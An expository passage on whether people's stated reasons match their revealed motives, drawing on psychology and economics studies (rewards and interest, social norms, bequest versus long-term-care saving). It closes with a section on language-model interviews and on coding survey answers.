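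Many later experiments used the measure to test how rewards affect interest. One group receives a reward for the task and another doesn't, and then both have a free period without rewards. Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). Many of the experimenters had also asked people how interesting they found the task, so the effect on behaviour can be compared with the effect on reports.

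| What participants received | Effect on free-choice behaviour | Effect on self-reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Reward for completing the task | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Reward for doing the task well | −0.28 | not significant |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.31 |

The numbers are differences between groups, in standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, −0.40 means that a random person from the rewarded group has a 61% chance of spending less free time on the task than a random person from the other group. The chance would be 54% for an effect of −0.15 and 50% for no effect.

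After the first two kinds of reward, reported interest fell along with behaviour, but less than half as far. Random error in the ratings could cause a gap like this, because it makes any difference between groups look smaller. If a share $\rho$ of the variance in ratings reflects real interest, an effect shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{\rho}$. To turn 0.40 into 0.15, $\rho$ would have to be 0.14, which would make 86% of the variance noise. With that much noise, positive feedback should also have changed ratings much less than behaviour, but it changed both about equally. The comparison is rough, since not every experiment used both measures, but it suggests that something other than noise contributed to the gap.

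People may have lost interest without noticing it or without wanting to say so, in which case their ratings overstate their curiosity. Or they may have stopped for a different reason. Someone who earned a dollar for each puzzle may feel that the job is over when the payments stop, even if she likes puzzles as much as before. Her rating would then be accurate, and the free-choice measure would understate her interest.

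### Persistence without interest

The free-choice measure can also make the opposite error and count uninterested people as interested. When the experimenter leaves the room, participants no longer have to worry about the experimenter's opinion of them, but they may still care about their opinion of themselves. Ryan, Koestner and Deci (1991) studied this problem in *Ego-involved persistence* by comparing task-involved people, who were absorbed in the activity itself, with ego-involved people, whose self-esteem depended on doing well. Researchers often make people ego-involved by telling them that the task tests their intelligence.

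In two experiments, the task-involved participants reported the interest, enjoyment and sense of choice that normally go with intrinsic motivation, but the ego-involved participants did not. A third experiment varied the feedback. In the free period, the ego-involved participants tended to persist less than the others if they had received positive feedback, and more if they had received no feedback.

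This pattern makes sense if they were trying to prove themselves. Someone who hears that she did well has proved herself and can stop, but without feedback she has a reason to keep trying. The third experiment therefore comes close to the test for a motive, because it removed the consideration and the action changed. An observer who measured only how long people continued would have thought the participants without feedback were more curious than the task-involved group, but the low ratings of interest pointed to the right explanation.

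The participants said how they felt about the task, and the experimenters inferred the motive from long persistence combined with low interest. The participants therefore did not have to explain their behaviour. A person could be wrong about why she kept going and still know that she wasn't enjoying the task. This fits the exception that Nisbett and Wilson made for knowledge of mental content.

Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) give a hypothetical example of a girl who studies very hard for a biology exam. An observer might admire her diligence, but when asked why she studied, she says she felt she had no choice and wanted to prove herself and live up to her family's standards. Her answer is informative partly because it is unflattering. A student who felt the same pressure but found it embarrassing could say that she loves biology, and the pressure would not be apparent from her hours of study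 or her answer. The 1991 results are differences between groups, so they don't measure how many people would do that.

### Two motives that both feel like curiosity

Someone may correctly say that she was curious without saying what she wanted from the information. In *Diverse motives for human curiosity*, Kobayashi, Ravaioli and three colleagues (2019) separated two possibilities. On each trial, a participant saw two lotteries and earned the sum of one prize drawn from each. She could choose one prize to see immediately, while the other stayed hidden. Her choice did not affect her earnings, so wanting money gave her no reason to prefer seeing either prize.

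The lotteries differed in the average size of their prizes and in how much the prizes varied. For most participants the variances were 3,200 and 800, so the variance of the total was 4,000. Looking at the prize from the more variable lottery reduces this to 800, and looking at the other reduces it to 3,200. The average size of the prizes doesn't affect these figures, so someone who only wanted to know her total as exactly as possible would look at the more variable lottery every time. Someone who wanted to enjoy the thought of a large prize, which the paper calls savouring, would look at the lottery with the higher average.

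The researchers estimated how strongly each motive affected each person by fitting the probability that she looked at the more variable lottery:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_{\text{var}} + w_{\text{EV}}\,\Delta EV)}}.$$

Here $\Delta EV$ is the average prize in the more variable lottery minus the average prize in the other. A positive $w_{\text{var}}$ means she is drawn to uncertainty even when the averages are equal, and a positive $w_{\text{EV}}$ means she is drawn to the higher average prize. Over 90 trials, $\Delta EV$ ranged from −90 to 90 points, which made it possible to distinguish the two motives.

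Of the 257 people in the analysis, 127 (49%) were drawn to both uncertainty and better prizes. Another 43 responded only to uncertainty and 45 only to the better prize, while 14 showed no consistent preference. The remaining 28 had at least one negative weight. When the prizes became losses, people tended to look at the smaller loss, as if to avoid dwelling on the larger one. Among the 140 people who did both the gain and loss versions, the two weights correlated across versions at 0.65 and 0.49, so they are fairly stable for each person.

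Participants may have thought their choice affected their pay, although they had confirmed that they understood the rules and they behaved differently in a second task where information did cost them points. In that task, they typically gave up only about 27 points for information, worth around five cents.

Eighty-nine students also filled in personality questionnaires, including scales for curiosity and sensation seeking. None of the scales predicted either weight in the version with gains. This is limited evidence against self-reports, because such scales measure a person's general habits rather than her reasons for looking at a particular prize, and 89 people are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

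The experiment shows that people can truthfully say "I was curious" and yet act differently from one another. Those who want to know their total will look whatever they expect to find, while the savourers are more likely to look away when the news is probably bad. If the researcher in the laboratory says she stays to see how her experiment comes out, we could ask whether she also stays on evenings when she expects it to fail.

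### What the neighbours do

An experimenter can test for a social motive by changing what people know about others, or who is present, and seeing whether their behaviour changes. In *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected* (2008), Nolan, Schultz and colleagues tested in this way whether other people's conduct affects energy use. They first surveyed 810 Californians. Respondents' beliefs about how much others saved energy predicted their own behaviour better than any other beliefs in the survey, such as those about the benefits of saving. But when respondents rated their reasons for saving energy, they rated other people's conduct lowest.

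The survey alone doesn't prove they were wrong. People who save energy may assume that everyone else does too, in which case the behaviour produces the belief. The survey also relies on people's own reports of how much they save.

The field experiment that followed avoids both problems. The researchers hung messages on the doors of 1,207 households in San Marcos, California, for four consecutive weeks, according to slides titled *The Constructive Destructive and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*. Three kinds of message each gave a different reason to save energy: it protects the environment, it is socially responsible or it saves money. A fourth kind told residents what their neighbours were doing, and a fifth only explained how to save energy. The researchers read the electricity meters and interviewed residents at home.

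After adjustment for earlier consumption, households that received a message about their neighbours used significantly less electricity than every other group. In the interviews, residents rated this message as the least motivating. Each household received only one kind of message, so the mismatch is between groups. We can't tell whether the residents who responded most to the message about their neighbours also rated it somewhat higher than others did.

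The residents misjudged the effect of a message, but they may still have been right about their motives. A message has an effect only if people learn something new from it. In the notation used for the late evenings, it changes the utility of saving energy by roughly $w\,\Delta x$, where $\Delta x$ is how much it changes their view of what saving offers. Suppose money has a weight of 2 and the neighbours' conduct a weight of 0.5. Everyone already knows that using less electricity saves money, so a reminder raises $x$ by only 0.1 and utility by 0.2. News about the neighbours might raise $x$ by 0.6 and utility by 0.3. The message about neighbours would then have the larger effect, even though money has four times the weight and residents would be right to call it the more important reason.

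It is also unclear what kind of motive the message appealed to. Residents may have wanted to fit in, or they may have taken their neighbours' conduct as evidence that saving energy was easy and worth doing. In the second case they were learning from others without seeking approval, and a resident who says she saved energy for the environment has not misstated her aim. The meter readings are the same either way, so to separate the two explanations an experimenter would have to vary whether neighbours can find out how much energy a household uses.

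Griskevicius, Cialdini and Goldstein (2008) nevertheless conclude in a review that people are surprisingly unaware of how much social norms affect them. All three worked on the San Marcos experiment, so the review is not an independent judgement of it.

Emily Pronin, Jonah Berger and Sarah Molouki found a related error in 2007. In studies on topics ranging from consumer purchases to political views, people saw others as more prone to conformity than themselves. This cannot be true of the group as a whole, since each person is also one of the others. The researchers' explanation is that people judge someone else's conformity by whether her opinions match those of her group, but judge their own by searching their thoughts for a wish to conform. When they find none, they conclude that they made up their own minds.

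The asymmetry could mean that people underestimate their own conformity or that they overestimate everyone else's. The San Marcos result makes the first more likely, at least for judgements about influence. It also suggests that observers could do better than the people themselves on the observer test here, though they did not for homes and films. An observer may notice that a person always agrees with her friends, which is evidence the person herself tends to disregard.

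None of these studies examines the wish for company, which is the social motive in the laboratory example. People who deny following the crowd may willingly say that they like company, because conforming suggests a lack of independence, while people usually see enjoying company as pleasant or neutral. The finding that people underreport social influence may therefore apply to the researcher if she stays because everyone else does, but much less if she stays for the conversation.

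### Goals announced in advance

If an action serves a goal, a person should stop or change it when it no longer helps. A further task in the lottery experiments is a simple case. Participants chose between a safe amount and a risky lottery, and this time their choice determined what they earned. They responded much more to average winnings, and much less to uncertainty, than they had when choosing which prize to look at. The weights each person gave these two factors were almost unrelated across the tasks, apart from a mild correlation for uncertainty, so how a person pursued money did little to predict which prize she looked at when her choice didn't affect her earnings.

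People often report their goals before they act, which gives these reports an advantage over reports of curiosity and social motives. Young children do this aloud without anyone asking, a habit known as private speech. Yuqing Du, Eliza Kosoy and colleagues recorded private speech in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), which compared adults, children and AI agents playing the game Crafter. Players gather materials, make tools and try to survive in a large open world.

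Du and colleagues examined how people's progress in exploring a game world related to three quantities: entropy (the variety of situations a player has reached), information gain (how much the player learns about the game) and empowerment (how much control the player has over what happens next). Entropy and empowerment were consistently related to progress, but information gain was not. The study also found preliminary evidence that private speech, especially speech that names a goal, helps children explore.

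If a child playing the game says that she needs wood and then walks to a tree, we can be fairly confident that wood was her goal, because anyone can check her claim within a minute. It is harder to know whether saying it affected what she did. Saying a goal aloud may help a child stick to it, or children who are better at the game may also talk more. If speech does guide the action, the report is no longer an explanation produced afterwards, and it makes more sense to write the joint probability as $P(r \mid w)\,P(b \mid w, r)$, where the behaviour depends on the report.

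Her goal also doesn't reveal her motive. She may want wood because she is curious what she can build, because her brother is watching or because she needs a shelter before dark. The girl in the biology example could have accurately reported her obvious goal of doing well in the exam, but only her further answer about proving herself and satisfying her family showed why the exam mattered to her.

There is some evidence that people overrate respectable goals as reasons for their behaviour. San Marcos residents rated the messages about saving money and protecting the environment as more motivating than the one about their neighbours, although the message about neighbours reduced consumption more. As with social influence, this is clearer evidence that residents misjudged the messages' effects than that they misreported what they care about.

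### Motives scored from stories

Psychologists also measure motives without asking people about them. They show people ambiguous pictures and have them write a story about each. One commonly used picture shows two women in a laboratory. A writer might describe a race to make a discovery, two friends talking over the day or a senior scientist keeping an eye on her assistant. Coders then count references to achievement (doing something well), affiliation (being close to others) and power (having an effect on people). The scores are supposed to reflect implicit motives, while questionnaires measure self-attributed ones.

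People who score high on one method are only slightly more likely to score high on the other, which suggests that the two methods measure different things. William Spangler's 1992 meta-analysis found an average correlation of about 0.09 for achievement, and a 2014 meta-analysis by Martin Köllner and Oliver Schultheiss found about 0.13 across the three motives.

Part of the problem is that a handful of stories gives a noisy score. Measurement error reduces a correlation according to

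$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2},$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Take reliabilities of 0.5 for the stories and 0.8 for the questionnaire. Two measures of exactly the same motive would then correlate at 0.63, and an observed correlation of 0.13 implies a true one of only 0.21. The two methods must be measuring largely different things, unless the stories are almost pure noise.

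In *How Do Self-Attributed and Implicit Motives Differ?* (1989), David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued that people have two kinds of motive, which affect different kinds of behaviour. Implicit motives, which the stories measure, come from pleasure in the activity itself and predict what people do of their own accord over long periods. Self-attributed motives, which the questionnaires measure, predict how people respond in structured situations, where there are social incentives to behave in a certain way. The three researchers rejected the view that the stories reveal what moves people and the questionnaires record what they like to think about themselves.

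Spangler's results partly support them. Story scores predicted behaviour better when the task itself offered a challenge, and questionnaires predicted it better when there were social incentives to achieve. If questionnaires measured only error, they would not have predicted behaviour in either case. On this reading, the researcher could be right to call herself ambitious, in the sense that she volunteers for difficult projects when her supervisor asks. Whether she stays late in the lab might depend more on how much she enjoys the work, which her description leaves out.

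Both methods describe a person in general, however, so the weak correlation between them does not show how well people explain particular actions. Someone with little interest in achievement, by either measure, may still stay late on Thursday because a report is due on Friday, and say so correctly. The stories and the questionnaire answers are both noisy effects of the motive, and the stories are not a behavioural standard because they too are something people produce with words.

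### Which motives get mistaken for others

Ratings of interest surely contain random error, as any rating does, but it averages out over more answers from more occasions. The gap between ratings and free-choice behavior after rewards is systematic. It appeared in the average of many experiments and would remain however many more people took part. If the free-choice measure is right, people overstate their interest. But the same kind of rating correctly identified the ego-involved participants, who could easily have claimed that they persisted out of interest.

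The direction of error is clearer for social influence, which people underrate. The form of the question affects whether they credit another motive instead. A resident who rates several reasons can give her neighbours a low score without raising any other score. If she may give only one reason, she has to name something, and the environment and her electricity bill both come easily to mind. Her answer then replaces a social motive with a goal. Repeating the question won't help if she gives the same substitute each time.

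People who make such errors are likely to cite a goal, because goals are easy to defend and people usually have one. The researcher who says she stayed to move the project along did move it along by staying, and she may even have been thinking about the project at the time. But she could still be wrong about whether she would have left if her colleagues had gone home.

How often this happens is unknown. To find out, an experimenter would have to establish each person's motive from behaviour, ask for their reason, and then count how often people moved by curiosity, company or a goal gave each of the three as their reason. The studies of rewards, energy use and conformity each provide some of this data, mostly as group averages. On the evidence so far, an admission of social influence deserves more weight than a denial, because few people seem likely to claim it falsely. For example, "I was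 only there because everyone else was" is better evidence of the researcher's motive than "I had to get the project finished."

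## How to ask for reasons

The wording of a question, when someone asks it and who asks all affect how informative the answer is. The researcher's supervisor might ask her on Friday why she stayed late all week, or she might use a form on her phone at six each evening to record what is on her mind. Her answers could well differ even if her motive were the same.

### During the decision or afterwards

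If the researcher thinks aloud while deciding whether to go home, and mentions that two friends are staying, company was evidently on her mind. By Friday she may have forgotten this. She will also know how the experiment turned out, and if it went well, she can easily say that she stayed for the result. Asking her during the decision avoids both problems but may change what she decides.

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that asking people to report their thoughts affects their thinking differently depending on the instruction. Someone told to think aloud says what is already going through her mind. If that is an image or a smell, she has to find words for it, which slows her down but, on their account, doesn't change the sequence of her thoughts. Someone told to explain herself also has to search her memory for a reason or construct one, and these new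 thoughts displace the ones she would otherwise have had.

In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this distinction by combining 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people performed (a correlation of −0.03), but people who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent groups. Both kinds of speaking tended to make the tasks take longer.

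Effects in opposite directions can average to almost zero. In 1989 Edward Russo, Eric Johnson and Debra Stephens found that thinking aloud improved people's choices between gambles and made their mental arithmetic worse. Most tasks in this literature also have right answers, but the decision whether to stay late in a laboratory doesn't, so thinking aloud could change a person's preference without making them perform worse. The meta-analysis is good evidence that thinking aloud disturbs people less than explaining does, but weaker evidence that it leaves their preferences unchanged.

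Thinking aloud also leaves out much of what we want to know, so we usually have to ask for reasons. The researcher might remark that the centrifuge is free until eight without saying why she wants to use it, and if she stays out of habit, she may not think of anything relevant.

### Explanations that change preferences

Asking people for reasons can change the preference that their answer is supposed to reveal. In a 1991 experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students tasted five strawberry jams that experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked. Some wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The ratings of the students who analysed their reasons had an average correlation of only 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for the other students. In another experiment, students who analysed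 their reasons were less likely to choose the psychology courses that earlier students had rated highly.

It is debatable whether the students' preferences got worse, since people can reasonably disagree with a magazine's ratings of jam. But the students were randomly assigned what to write about, so the difference between the groups shows that their preferences did change. Wilson and Schooler think that people mention whatever comes to mind and is easy to put into words, and then bring their opinion into line with what they have said. The change may not last. In a 1993 study by Wilson and colleagues, students who had analysed their reasons chose a humorous poster over an art print more often than students who had not, though most of them still took an art print. A few weeks later, those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice than the other students.

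If the researcher has to explain every Friday why she stayed late, she may come to think of her evenings as work on the project, because progress is easier to describe than the pleasure of having people around. She might then start going home as soon as the day's task is done. Her later behaviour would match her answers, but both would be misleading about why she stayed in the first week. One safeguard is to ask only a random half of the people and compare how the two halves behave afterwards. Any systematic difference is an effect of asking, though this method means collecting only half as many reports.

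### Open questions, lists and imagined choices

An open question such as "Why did you stay?" allows answers that nobody anticipated, such as the warmth of the laboratory. But people leave out much that they would agree with if someone mentioned it. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list, 62% chose it, but only 5% gave a similar answer when the question was open.

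If the researcher doesn't mention company in an open answer, this is therefore weak evidence that company doesn't matter to her. A list, however, can suggest a consideration she hadn't thought of, and it gives her no way to name one that is missing. An interviewer can get some of the benefit of both by asking the open question before the list can influence her answer.

Asking for one main reason also loses information about the others. Having people rate each reason keeps that information, but people use scales differently. One person's 5 may be another's 7, so comparing a person's ratings with each other is safer than comparing them with somebody else's. Ratings of feelings may be more useful than ratings of reasons, as they were for the ego-involved students, whose low ratings of interest in the task helped to explain why they persisted.

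You could instead ask what she would do if the circumstances changed: "Suppose your colleagues were away for ten evenings. On how many would you stay?" The three researchers with different motive weights from the late-evening example would say about seven, three and six, if they predicted themselves correctly. These answers clearly distinguish the one who comes only for the company. A researcher doesn't have to know why she stays to answer correctly, since she might just remember similar evenings. But nobody can check her answer, because the ten evenings are imaginary.

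### Flattering answers

People tend to give answers that make a good impression, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. The easiest remedy is to let people answer without an interviewer. In 2005, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau surveyed University of Maryland graduates about matters such as failed courses, which they could check against the university's records. Graduates who answered on a website admitted more, and were more accurate, than those who spoke to an interviewer on the telephone. But without an interviewer, nobody can clear up a misunderstanding or follow up a vague answer. Privacy also does little to correct the answers people give to keep a good opinion of themselves.

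Another remedy uses chance to keep individual answers private. In a variant of a method that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads she says yes regardless of the truth, and on tails she answers honestly. Suppose the question is whether she stays late mainly because others do, and that this is true of 30% of people. Then 65% will say yes, and the interviewer can work back to the 30% without knowing which people said yes because of the coin.

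With this method, the interviewer needs about 4.3 times as many people to estimate the 30% as precisely as honest direct answers would. A bigger drawback for preference learning is that a yes reveals little about the person who gives it. It raises the probability that she stays because others do from 30% to only 46%, since most people who say yes do so because of how the coin landed. This uncertainty makes her willing to be honest, but it also hides her motive from anyone trying to learn it. List experiments, in which people say only how many statements on a list are true of them, have the same drawback.

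An interviewer can also ask about other people, with a question such as "Why do your colleagues stay late?" This may let the respondent attribute her own motive to them without embarrassment. But she may instead describe her colleagues, and studies by Pronin, Berger and Molouki suggest that she will think they conform more than she does.

An interviewer can make a respondent choose between two reasons that sound equally good, such as helping a colleague and finishing the project. The respondent then can't look better by picking one over the other. But someone first has to find out how good each reason sounds, and the choice shows only which of the two matters more to the respondent.

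### Why retirees hold on to their savings

Asking about imagined choices is most useful when two motives nearly always lead to the same behaviour. For example, many retired people spend their savings more slowly than standard economic theory predicts. They may want to leave money to their children (a bequest motive), or they may fear the cost of long-term care. A year in a shared room in an American nursing home cost $66,800 on average in 2006. Saving serves both purposes, because any money not needed for care goes to the heirs.

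The economists Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes described this problem in 2002, but they still had to decide how strong a bequest motive to put in their own model. They set it low because more people in the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey, said they were saving for emergencies and illness than for children and estates.

Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2007), in *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?*, considered the reasons people give for saving to be weak evidence of their motives. A person may name emergencies because they come to mind first and still care a great deal about leaving money to her heirs. Counting the reasons people cite doesn't show how much they would give up to prepare for emergencies or to leave a bequest.

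The team therefore wrote "strategic survey questions", which put the respondent in an imagined situation where the two motives conflict. In one, the respondent wins \$100,000 and must immediately divide it between two locked boxes. Money in the care box can pay only for private long-term care, which costs \$50,000 a year. Money in the bequest box goes to her heirs when she dies, and she must not tell anyone about it. A second version raises the prize to \$250,000.

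The boxes stop the same dollar from serving both purposes, but they don't completely separate the motives. A rich woman might put everything in the bequest box because she can already afford care. Someone with less money might fill the care box and then feel free to leave her other savings to her children. To interpret the division, the economists have to consider what else each person owns.

Another question removes most of these complications by asking all respondents to imagine the end of life. They are 85, live alone, have \$200,000 and an income of \$25,000, and will spend their last year in care. Medicaid, the public programme for people with little money, would pay for a place and leave the \$200,000 for their heirs, but they would have less choice, worse care on average and no income to spend. Private care would reduce the bequest by \$50,000. After choosing between the two, respondents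 state the most they would pay out of the \$200,000 for private care.

### What the retirees chose

In September 2006, an online survey company put these questions to people aged 55 and over, most of them retired. The *Internet Appendix for "The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?"* (Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues, 2010) reports that 1,085 people met the selection criteria. The researchers removed 147 for clearly flawed answers, such as total spending of a dollar a year, which left 938. The median respondent took 22 minutes.

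Of the 938, 83% preferred private care at \$50,000, and half would have paid at least that much. With the smaller prize, 32% split the money equally between the boxes. No single answer was popular across the questions, and substantial groups took the extremes. Both times, 126 people put everything into the bequest box, and another 120 did the same with the care box. Reversing the order of the options made no significant difference.

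| Average share of the money spent on care | With children | Without children |
|---|---|---|
| Locked boxes, \$100,000 | 51.5% | 68.5% |
| Locked boxes, \$250,000 | 47% | 64% |
| Avoiding Medicaid at the end of life | 31.5% | 42.5% |

The answers of people with and without children differ in the direction one would expect if they reflect real priorities. People who had made a will or set up a trust also put less into the care box. These patterns show that the answers weren't random, but they would also appear if everyone exaggerated their generosity by the same amount.

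### From answers to motive weights

To estimate each person's motives, Ameriks and colleagues combined her answers with how much she actually spent. In their model, a retiree decides each year how much to spend, knowing her chances of illness, long-term care and death. With the paper's values for risk aversion and other constants, and amounts in thousands of dollars, spending $c$ in a year and leaving a bequest $b$ have the utilities

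$$u(c) = -\frac{1}{2(c-5)^2}, \qquad v(b) = -\frac{w_b}{2(1+b/w_b)^2}.$$

The 5 stands for bare subsistence, and $w_b$ is the weight of the bequest motive. Without risk or discounting, a person who spends $c$ a year would leave $w_b(c-6)$, so a weight of 10 means she would leave ten times the amount she spends each year above \$6,000. The other unknown, $m$, is the amount of ordinary spending that would be as good as a year in Medicaid care. A low $m$ means she dreads Medicaid and has a strong reason to save to avoid it.

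Suppose she would pay at most $p$ for private care in the end-of-life question. At that price the two kinds of care are equally attractive to her. Leaving out any discounting of the bequest, this means that

$$u(25) + v(200-p) = u(m) + v(200).$$

If her answer is \$50,000, a bequest weight of 10 gives an $m$ of about \$12,300, and a weight of 30 gives about \$6,800. Both pairs of values fit her answer, because someone who cares more about her heirs must dread Medicaid more to take the same amount from them. Her answer alone therefore doesn't identify her motives.

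Her actual spending also fits many combinations of the two motives, but it restricts them in the opposite direction. If she cares more about her heirs, she must dread Medicaid less, or she would be spending even less than she does. On a graph, the combinations that fit her answer form a rising line, those that fit her spending form a falling one, and the estimate is the point where the lines cross.

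With more than one answer, the lines rarely all meet at a point, so the researchers took the pair on the spending line that came closest to the answers. This amounts to a reporting model in which reported spending is exact and each answer is the truth plus a random error averaging zero. The model allows for carelessness, but not for a general tendency to sound generous.

The researchers limited the estimation to single people, because couples' plans are harder to model, and 268 of the 498 single respondents qualified. For more than 90% of them, a bequest motive with a weight at or near zero could explain their spending alone, and only five needed a weight above 40. When the researchers included the answers too, more than a quarter had a weight above 40 and fewer than half had one below 10. The method gave exact estimates for 238 people. For the other 30, it reduced the average width of the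 range of possible weights from 74 to 4.

Fear of Medicaid varied just as much. More than a quarter considered a year of Medicaid care barely better than subsistence, while about 30% considered it as good as spending \$20,000 or more. People without children feared it more. These estimates suggest that retirees with and without children may save similar amounts for different reasons. Earlier economists had concluded that bequests can't matter much because the two groups spend at similar rates.

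The precision of these estimates depends heavily on the model. No combination of its two motives could explain the reported spending of 181 of the 498 single people. Of these, 104 spent too much to fit the model and 77 too little. On average, they answered the survey questions similarly to the other single people, so leaving them out probably didn't distort the overall pattern of answers. But because the model fails for over a third of people, it may also be wrong about the motives of some people whose spending it fits.

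### Can imagined choices be trusted?

People don't always do what they say they would do. In 2005, James Murphy and three colleagues reviewed 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay for something with what they or others actually paid. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35, so the hypothetical payments tended to be too high. The retirees had even less experience to base their answers on, since few of them can have chosen care in their last year of life. They may also have enjoyed thinking of themselves as people who would leave a lot to their families.

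Ameriks and colleagues accept that the answers are "doubtless subject to many biases", but see no reason to think them unconnected to people's real motives, especially as many respondents were willing to put themselves before their heirs. This shows that people could resist giving the flattering answer, but the average answer could still be wrong. A shared bias of even moderate size would make everyone's estimated bequest motive too strong.

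Another concern is that the end-of-life question included a remark that Medicaid care is worse on average. The researchers regard this as common knowledge. They also point out that people had already answered the questions about the boxes, which didn't mention the quality of Medicaid, and that those answers implied an even stronger dislike of it. This is somewhat reassuring, but asking the question without the remark would have been a better test.

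The subtitle of the final article, *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?* (Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues, 2011), refers to "public care aversion" instead of the precautionary motives in the 2007 subtitle. Members of the team later improved the questions. *Measuring and Modeling Intergenerational Links in Relation to Long-Term Care* (Caplin, Luo and McGarry, 2018) includes one from a later survey of customers of the investment company Vanguard. The respondent imagines that she is 80 and has a 25% chance of needing help with daily activities for all of next year. She divides \$100,000 between a plan that pays \$4 for every dollar she puts in if she needs help and another that returns each dollar if she doesn't.

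Suppose she puts \$40,000 into the first plan. She is then choosing to have \$160,000 if she needs care and \$60,000 if she doesn't. If $\sigma$ measures her risk aversion and $\theta$ how much more she values money when she needs care, the simplest version of the model gives

$$\theta = 0.75\left(\frac{160}{60}\right)^{\sigma}.$$

The same answer implies a $\theta$ of about 14 if $\sigma$ is 3, but only about 5 if $\sigma$ is 2. The economists therefore need other questions to measure risk aversion.

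Caplin and colleagues also gave up some precision for clarity. Insurance at fair odds would have paid \$4 for every \$3 in the second plan, but they judged that this would confuse people. They had respondents take a comprehension test before answering, and report that respondents generally did well. Understanding the question removes one source of error, though people may still predict inaccurately.

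### Comparing the answers with real choices

In *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving*, Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2020) asked 1,241 single Vanguard customers hypothetical questions. They estimated people's preferences from the answers alone, from actual wealth alone and from both together. All three sets of estimates implied that people value spending on care highly and save a good deal for it, though the estimates from wealth alone were imprecise. This agreement supports the use of hypothetical questions better than the plausibility of the answers does, because wealth results from real decisions. However, all three sets of estimates used the same model, so the agreement depends on that model being right.

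People valued an extra dollar more for long-term care than for a bequest, however much they already had for each. Yet when Ameriks and colleagues simulated people's lives, the two motives contributed about equally to saving, presumably partly because everyone dies but not everyone needs long-term care. An earlier version of their paper had concluded that care was significantly more important than bequests for saving, so the balance between the motives was sensitive to changes in the analysis.

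Other evidence points towards a strong bequest motive. Ralph Koijen, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (a member of the original team) and Motohiro Yogo inferred one from the insurance people buy, and also found that people value money less in poor health. Lee Lockwood inferred a strong bequest motive from wealth and insurance purchases. Few people insure against the cost of care, which is puzzling if they fear it so much. Ameriks and colleagues reply that the available policies are poor, so people who refuse them might still value good cover. Real choices therefore need interpretation too, and in this case it depends on what buyers think of the product.

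A real choice is more informative when it has fewer complications. In *Intentional Bequest Motives and the Choice of Annuity*, Liu, Song and Zhu (2023) studied retirees in Singapore who had to choose between two pension plans, one with higher payments and the other with a larger bequest. About 20% chose the larger bequest, which supports the view that some people save for their heirs on purpose. The other 80% may still have cared about their heirs, but not enough to accept lower payments.

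Answers to different hypothetical questions don't always agree either. In a survey experiment with Canadian households, Michaud and St-Amour (2026), in *Longevity, Health and Housing Risks Management in Retirement*, found that bequest motives matter, but that people value spending much less when they are disabled. The Vanguard customers valued such spending more than ordinary spending. The Canadian survey asked different questions of people with different public insurance, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other, but they show that it is risky to apply an estimate from one country or questionnaire to another.

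### Interviews by language models

Strategic questions work only for motives someone thought of in advance. An interviewer can find others by asking follow-up questions, but interviewing hundreds of people takes a long time. A language model can interview everyone who is willing to talk, and people may be more candid with it. In a 2014 study by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people who believed a virtual interviewer was automated were less afraid to disclose things about themselves than people who believed a human was operating it.

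Follow-up questions have their own drawbacks. Asking "why?" prompts an explanation, the kind of report most likely to change what people think. A model may also suggest a motive by asking about it, and each person gets a slightly different interview. If the researcher mentions her friends only after the model has asked whether she was lonely, her answer means something different than it would in reply to an open question. The reporting model therefore has to consider the whole conversation.

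In a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), such interviews predicted people's survey answers better than their choices in games played for money. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model used the transcripts to predict how each person would answer other questions and play the games. On a standard social survey, the model predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as they reproduced those answers themselves two weeks later. For the games, the transcripts gave no clear advantage over a short demographic description. The interviews covered people's lives in general, so the study didn't test reasons given for particular choices.

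In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic made a rough comparison between interviews and recorded behaviour. It used its model Claude to interview 1,250 professionals about how they use AI. About 65% said they mainly used it to help with their work, and 35% said they mainly had it do the work for them. In the company's records of conversations with Claude, the shares were 47% and 49%. People may prefer to describe themselves as the ones doing the work. But the records covered other users, counted conversations rather than people, and would miss any work done on a draft after it was copied out of the chat.

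## Systems that combine stated reasons with choices

Most methods for learning preferences need numbers or categories, so someone first has to turn an answer like "it was a nice evening" into a label such as "company". Survey researchers call this coding. The method then needs a rule for combining the labels with the person's choices. Researchers have tried such rules on a survey about energy policy and on comparisons between simulated robots. Both sets of results depended heavily on what the rule assumed about the reasons people give.

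### Turning answers into labels

Every year from 2014 to 2020, members of a German survey panel could write down their three most important reasons for taking part, each on its own line. To test whether language models could code such answers, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, took 5,072 that two survey researchers had already sorted, independently of each other, into 22 categories. The two researchers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91. If $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two coders agree, and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

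$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

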